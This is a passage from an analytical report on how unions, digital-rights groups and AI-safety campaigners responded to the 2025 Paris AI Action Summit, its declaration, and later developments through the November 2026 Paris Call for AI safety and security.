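In La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), the coalition promised joint actions to turn the manifesto into policy. It had an opportunity within weeks, when the National Assembly was examining a bill to "simplify economic life". Article 15 of the bill would let the government name very large data centres "projects of major national interest".

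According to La Quadrature du Net's *« Simplification » Bill* (2025), that status would allow the state to rewrite local planning documents to fit a project, shorten public consultation, and grant exemptions from environmental rules, including those on protected species. The government said it had sites of at least 40 hectares in mind. La Quadrature du Net argued that data centres in Marseille had taken scarce waterfront land and delayed the electrification of the quays, so cruise ships kept polluting a nearby district.

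La Quadrature du Net and the other members of Hiatus called for Article 15 to be deleted from the bill and for a two-year moratorium on data centres above 2,000 square metres or 2 megawatts, to allow time for a public debate, perhaps a citizens' convention. This threshold was far below the size of the projects in the bill, but La Quadrature du Net said the moratorium would still allow medium-sized centres and any that public authorities needed.

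The coalition found allies in parliament, but none of their amendments passed. Davi and Belluco (2025) proposed a moratorium with the same thresholds in *Amendement n° CS1239*, which the committee rejected in March. Before the plenary debate in April, officials of the National Assembly ruled similar amendments inadmissible under Article 40 of the Constitution, which bars members from adding to public costs or reducing public revenue. La Quadrature du Net's *Simplification’ law* reported the ruling with some disbelief, since the committee had debated the same idea without difficulty. Attempts to delete the article also failed. Bouloux (2025) tabled *Amendement n° 1361* in cooperation with La Quadrature du Net but withdrew it before discussion, and the Assembly voted down Bonnet's *Amendement n° 2065*.

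The bill then stalled, and Hiatus turned to other work. In August 2025 it helped lead a workshop on AI at a summer university of social movements in Bordeaux. La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) called the coalition's launch a success, but the group wanted Hiatus to become more independent of it. The group had also lost a long-standing funder and ended the year almost €50,000 in deficit, and its campaigner on surveillance and AI had left.

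Parliament adopted the law in April 2026. On 21 May the Constitutional Council struck down 25 of its articles because they had no link to the original bill. The CFDT, a large union federation outside Hiatus that had also warned about the law, welcomed the decision (Guimbretiere 2026, *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique*). The data-centre provision survived and is now Article 35.

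The final version limits the status in two ways that bear on the coalition's original complaints. According to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Loi n°2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie économique*, the status speeds up changes to planning documents and connection to the grid, but it does not give a data centre the "imperative reason of major public interest" that a developer needs for an exemption from the rules on protected species. Authorities may also refuse a building permit where water is scarce. La Quadrature du Net had raised objections on both points in March 2025, but so had other opponents of the bill, and there is no good evidence that Hiatus won these limits. The coalition did not get the deletion or the moratorium.

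The demand for a moratorium has since spread. Hiver (2026) described in *«On n'en veut pas»* ("We don't want them") how local groups opposed to data centres in France were starting to coordinate nationally. In the same month, more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries to call for a halt to new projects (Jahangir, 2026, *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*). The organisers Jahangir interviewed came from Britain, Spain and Ireland. Hiatus was early to make this demand in France, but much of the movement developed independently of it.

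### Unions inside the summit

Other unions appealed directly to the summit. On 10 February the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), whose member unions represent 45 million workers, sent Macron an open letter. Davies reported its three main demands in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*: rules on AI in the workplace, more union representation at future summits, and strict enforcement of competition law, up to and including the break-up of the largest technology companies. The ETUC argued that workers would lose any benefit from AI if a handful of companies monopolised it.

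The same day, Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, spoke on the main stage. The federation of service-sector unions has more than 20 million members, and its *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) called her one of the few participants who spoke directly for workers. She shared the panel with the heads of Airbus, the recruitment company Adecco and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. She said AI would probably displace many millions of people within five years even on modest projections, and that unions had long experience negotiating over new technology. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, presented a project that organises African workers in the data supply chain.

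Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), spoke on its behalf. The ITUC demanded a say for unions in how employers introduce AI, human oversight of decisions about jobs and pay, and a binding ILO convention on platform work. Manzi called a future of work shaped by AI "inevitable" but said its outcomes were still open. Hiatus had written that the spread of AI may seem inevitable but that its members would not give up. This disagreement affects strategy, because a union that thinks it can stop AI has less reason to bargain over its terms.

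Many organisations took part on both sides. Solidaires signed the Hiatus manifesto, and its IT and postal unions spoke at the counter-summit. But its tax officials' union had also testified at the citizens' morning on 7 February, as the record of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique shows. En chair et en os, a translators' collective that backed the counter-summit, had testified there too.

### The employers' pledge

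The unions inside the summit could point to one result of their own. More than 70 employers signed the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), which has six objectives:

- Promote dialogue with workers' representatives about adopting, deploying and assessing AI, including through collective bargaining.
- Invest in training, and work with unions on new skills.
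- Protect health, safety, autonomy and dignity at work.
- Prevent discrimination in recruitment and in access to training.
- Protect the privacy of workers and applicants, and guard against the misuse of digital surveillance.
- Spread the benefits of AI more widely, and require AI suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages, for the people who prepare their data.

The first objective responds to the workers' complaint at the citizens' morning about the lack of consultation. The supply-chain clause is the most concrete and covers people like those Kgomo represented. But most commitments are to "promote", "support" or "address" something, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken them. The pledge does not commit companies to avoiding layoffs, although Hoffman had warned of mass displacement. It also does not require decisions about hiring or dismissal to be made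 by a person.

Companies also committed to measuring their own progress. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, and the companies' first self-assessments could then form a joint report for the 2026 G7 summit in France. The pledge provides for no outside audit and no penalties. It is unclear whether the indicators appeared on time or whether any joint results reached the G7, so the pledge is not yet evidence that employers changed their practices.

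UNI Global Union welcomed the pledge, but in its *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), Hoffman called it a complement to regulation, not a replacement, and asked for concrete action in the following weeks. A union can quote the pledge to a signatory that refuses to negotiate, but the pledge is much less useful to workers who have no union.

### Protests and the question of a boycott

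PauseAI, an international network of volunteers, had different aims from Hiatus and the unions. It campaigns for a halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's best until developers know how to keep them under control. It complained that the organisers had given safety very little time, and wanted to keep the summit but refocus it on safety. In *Next International Protest*, PauseAI asked governments to work towards treaties on the most serious risks and international bodies to enforce them. Vinje (2025) promoted a petition to make safety the focus of this and later summits.

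PauseAI listed protests in 18 cities for 7 to 11 February, including Paris, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne, though details for Zürich and Milan were still missing. PauseAI NYC's event page, *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, mentions 17 protests besides its own. Both sources describe plans and give no turnout. For London, Valentine Jones reported in a local newspaper article, *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, that around 20 people met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. Joseph Miller, a co-host, said that governments were racing ahead "with no consent from society". Hiatus also demanded democratic control, but its manifesto concerns harms that AI already causes and does not mention loss of control over future systems.

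AGAIP (2025), a small "anti-industrial" student assembly in Paris, went further than any of these organisations. It announced that its members had blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences, on the morning of 7 February. They wanted to stop classes that celebrated technological development and to debate with the students there.

None of this amounts to a boycott. The statements by Hiatus, the artists' unions, the ETUC and PauseAI mention no declined invitations or walkouts, and it is not known whether the counter-summit's organisers were invited. Some strong critics did attend the summit. Both executive directors of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, went and later published their criticisms (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *AI Action Summit in Paris*).

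On 2 April 2026, more than a year after the summit, the journalists' unions SNJ, SNJ-CGT and CFDT-Journalistes refused to attend a National Assembly round table on AI, education and culture. They explained in *Mission parlementaire sur l'IA* (2026) that they would not help normalise the far right, since a far-right deputy chaired the parliamentary mission behind the event.

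## Reactions to the investment announcements and the unsigned declaration

Before the summit, its opponents had mostly criticised its general direction. From 10 February, they and the groups inside the Grand Palais could respond to two very large investment programmes and a joint declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

### The money and the speeches

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the following years. According to La Quadrature du Net, the largest parts were €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a giant data centre and €20 billion from the Canadian fund Brookfield for a similar project. Most accounts call the €109 billion private investment, although the largest contributor was another state. La Quadrature du Net separately mentioned €10 billion that the French public investment bank would put into AI companies.

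The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. According to CSIS, more than 60 companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion through a private initiative, and the Commission would add €50 billion. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

All these figures were pledges, as was the $400 million for Current AI, which was less than half a percent of the French total.

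The leaders' speeches matched the announcements. Macron said he wanted to accelerate, and promised investors simpler procedures. He promoted French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on President Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and that the EU would cut bureaucracy. Neither rejected regulation altogether. Macron said in his closing address that without rules they could trust, people would reject AI as unreliable (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). His minister Clara Chappaz had made much the same argument at the citizens' morning.

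US Vice-President JD Vance was far more hostile to regulation. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He attacked EU laws on online platforms and data protection, and welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" he noticed in other people's remarks. He also argued that large technology companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. France's AI commission had voiced a similar suspicion in 2024.

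### What the declaration contains

The declaration has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. The signatories also welcomed three concrete measures: the public interest AI platform, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The text sets no deadlines and does not commit any signatory to spending money.

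One short paragraph of the declaration deals with safety. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The signatories promise only to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The paragraph does not mention the misuse of advanced systems to cause severe harm, or the loss of human control.

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. *Leaked*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the Paris text has no thresholds and no plan for developing them. Experts in the pre-summit consultation had also asked for thresholds.

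The final text is almost word for word the same as a draft dated 30 January that Transformer had obtained. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the opening. NGOs that hoped to improve the wording in Paris were therefore probably too late. The consultation may have had some effect earlier. Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received, and called it an "important step forward".

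### Who signed

Reported numbers of signatories range from 57 to 62. The final official list, which Prime Minister of Canada (2025) reproduced, has 60 entries: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French version, AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) therefore gives the correct number of countries.

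The lowest count, 57 countries, comes from an earlier version of the declaration, AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. The widely reported figure of 61 matches neither version's list. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed that figure to the Élysée, the French presidency.

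The earlier version also listed signatories from outside government, including the European consumer federation BEUC, the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the AI company Hugging Face. None of them is on the final list. It is unclear why, or whether they had been allowed to change the text before endorsing it.

China signed the declaration, which surprised some observers. The United States and Britain did not, and neither did four other countries that had signed at Bletchley: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and Britain had refused to sign. The list of signatories shows that the four did not sign, but not whether they refused.

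### Two refusals for different reasons

Washington did not immediately explain in detail why it did not sign the declaration, so its reasons are known mainly from press reports and Vance's speech. According to CSIS, the US government reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. Transformer had predicted such objections from the draft's wording alone.

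Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the United States had also set conditions for the text: no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the organisers met only the condition on existential risk, and they may have needed little persuasion, since Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that it pointed to other agreements Britain had signed in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

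The United States reportedly objected that the declaration contained too much, while the British government said it contained too little. Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and a long-standing British preference for lighter rules than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

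RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted the refusal more kindly, suggesting that, together with Britain's continued funding of safety research, it could be a defence of the Bletchley legacy. The declaration says almost nothing about security, which gives this interpretation some support. But a government that wanted a stronger text could have published the changes it had asked for, and without them it is hard to tell whether the objection was principled or just convenient.

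### Critics who wanted more on safety

The Future of Life Institute had asked France for red lines and independent checks on companies. When the declaration contained neither, the institute called on countries not to sign it, describing it as extremely vague and unambitious. Deccan Herald quoted the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, as calling such ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, had already dismissed the leaked draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

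Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just giving it a lower priority. Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around Paris. He admitted that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing, and he advised against trying to restore the old agenda at the next summit. He thought a meeting that tried to cover extreme risk, inclusion, everyday harms and faster growth together would produce weak results on all of them. He proposed a separate process for the security of the most advanced models, an idea similar to the two tracks the Future of Life Institute had suggested.

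Calling for countries to refuse to sign the declaration was a risky tactic. A refusal can put pressure on hosts if the countries that refuse agree on what they want instead. The United States and Britain both refused but did not agree on an alternative, and the American government wanted less regulation, so the Future of Life Institute could hardly present their refusals as support for its own position.

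The Ada Lovelace Institute shared part of this criticism without calling for a refusal. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* reported that the institute had warned about the declaration's weakness before the text was released. Gaia Marcus complained that the text did not build on earlier safety commitments and offered no tools for holding companies accountable for harm. Her concerns went beyond loss of control, and she also wanted governments to invest in alternatives so that the public would not pay "extortionate rent to a few large companies for a generation". On that point, she gave the summit some credit for Current AI and the sustainability coalition.

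### Critics of Britain's refusal

Other organisations were more troubled by the missing signatures than by the wording. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said Britain's refusal to sign risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. The charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, wanted stronger action against AI-generated misinformation. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, told Computer Weekly that 88% of the technology experts it had surveyed thought it important for the government to take a lead on global ethical standards. He added that the government could do so with or without a declaration.

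Jeni Tennison, who directs Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for a public voice in decisions about data, was not surprised by the American refusal to sign the declaration. She was less sure why Britain had refused, and wondered whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". She also found a contradiction in Vance's speech. He had praised competition from new companies and a voice for workers, but she thought both required regulation.

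If the declaration was as empty as the Future of Life Institute thought, Britain lost little by refusing to sign it. Full Fact had more reason than most to value the text, because the integrity of information was one of the few risks on which the signatories promised further work. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to information integrity but regretted that no concrete measures came with it. The declaration made no comparable promise to organisations worried about loss of control.

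### Critics of deregulation and of acceleration

Human rights and digital rights organisations were more concerned about the direction of the whole summit than about the declaration alone. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), by the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, rejected the assumptions that AI is naturally a force for good and that regulation prevents innovation. It called the declaration's language on human rights "weak and generic". It also observed that the summit had concentrated on private companies and neglected public bodies' use of AI in welfare, migration and policing, where some of the most serious risks arise.

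ARTICLE 19 feared that the new mood in Brussels would weaken enforcement of the AI Act. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had similar concerns after sending representatives to Paris. EDRi (2025) accused EU leaders of giving in to the United States, the technology industry and some member states, and of sacrificing human rights and environmental protection.

The directors of AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp, objected mainly to the idea that bigger AI is better. In their view, European governments wanted to copy the American approach, with ever larger models and data centres, lighter rules and an assurance that nuclear power would take care of the environmental damage. Müller and Spielkamp wanted smaller systems aimed at specific problems. They welcomed Current AI and thought the debate on AI's environmental impact had become a permanent part of international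 politics. But they declined to join the sustainability coalition, which they regarded as window-dressing because it imposed no enforceable duties.

La Quadrature du Net went further and opposed acceleration itself, whether of investment, of deregulation or of AI in public services. It noted that France was finding billions for AI just after parliament had passed what the group called the most austere budget in 25 years. It thought European leaders were imitating the United States and China while saying they offered a humanist alternative to both, and it warned of a "headlong rush" towards "techno-fascism". The group gave concrete evidence of hasty investment and looser planning rules, such as the French simplification bill, but its warning of techno-fascism rests mostly on Europe's political associations at the time.

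These organisations could all call the summit too friendly to industry, but they would not have agreed on what a better declaration should say. The Future of Life Institute wanted international limits on the most capable models, ARTICLE 19 wanted human rights at the centre of regulation, and La Quadrature du Net considered the AI Act itself a form of industry self-regulation, full of exceptions.

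### Two replies to the critics

Some observers did not share the safety campaigners' regrets. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, and two colleagues from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move away from rhetoric about "AI safety" and existential threats. They thought the declaration's attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work was closer to people's common concerns. They agreed with Vance that large companies may benefit from rules made in the name of safety, but doubted that his government would enforce competition law or strengthen unions. Without those measures, they saw little chance of AI that benefits workers.

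Tasioulas and colleagues defended the summit only in part. They also saw a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. Their argument answers those who wanted another Bletchley, but it does not address the objection of ARTICLE 19, which wanted the same subjects on the agenda and found the commitments on them empty. The two agendas are also compatible. ARTICLE 19 itself quoted Bletchley's warning of "significant risks" with approval, contrasting it with the optimism in Paris.

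Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that ended in handshakes and warm words, but that the ones that mattered had produced "institutions, money, change and delivery". By that measure, he rated Current AI, the sustainability coalition, open-source tools and the French funds for adopting AI far above the communiqué.

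Bracken is right that a non-binding text achieves little by itself. But Current AI's slow start shows how hard it is for the institutions he praised to pass his test. The test also favours whatever attracts the most money, which in Paris was data centres. The critics' complaint was that the large sums went to expansion, while rights and safety received only supportive language.

### From Paris to New Delhi

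European policy soon moved in the direction the critics had feared. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Tasioulas and colleagues noted that American businesses had criticised the proposal, and saw a "Trump factor" drawing the EU towards lighter regulation. The Commission also withdrew a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, a decision EDRi blamed on industry pressure and national security concerns. Both decisions fit the priorities von der Leyen had set out at the summit, though the timing does not prove that the summit caused either one.

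Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS saw this as another sign that the word "safety" was falling out of favour. The change also fit Britain's stated reason for not signing the declaration, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to focus on security risks, which he thought the Trump administration would find easier to accept.

Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because the results were so thin. The series continued, and in New Delhi in February 2026 the hosts got signatures that France had failed to get. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China and the EU among the signatories. The National (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and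 organisations, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted AI. The Indian government said it aimed to have the benefits of AI shared equitably across humanity. This goal is close to the Paris language on inclusion, so such language evidently did not stop the United States from endorsing the declaration. The emphasis on national sovereignty may have helped. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary, which may also have helped. Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments in New Delhi. The wider agreement did not bring the binding rules that most critics of the Paris summit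 had wanted.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron returned to the subject his summit had played down. He brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and spoke of "real risks to our collective security". The result was Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists earlier work on which it builds, including the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting, but leaves out the 2025 Paris summit. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three main parts:

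- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose known risks, support independent testing, and keep the means to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use.
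- The signatories will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris Call is much closer to what safety groups had asked for in February 2025, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, supports it. But developers need to help outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the commitments have no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Governments had promised in Seoul, two and a half years earlier, to work on such limits.

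The published lists of signatories disagree. Stanciuc counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It is probably more reliable on the countries, because the Netherlands was a signatory. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion.

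The Call offers less to the other critics of the 2025 summit. It recognises that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage. The EU had given up its liability proposal the year before. The Call contains no commitments on discrimination, working conditions or the energy and water that data centres use.
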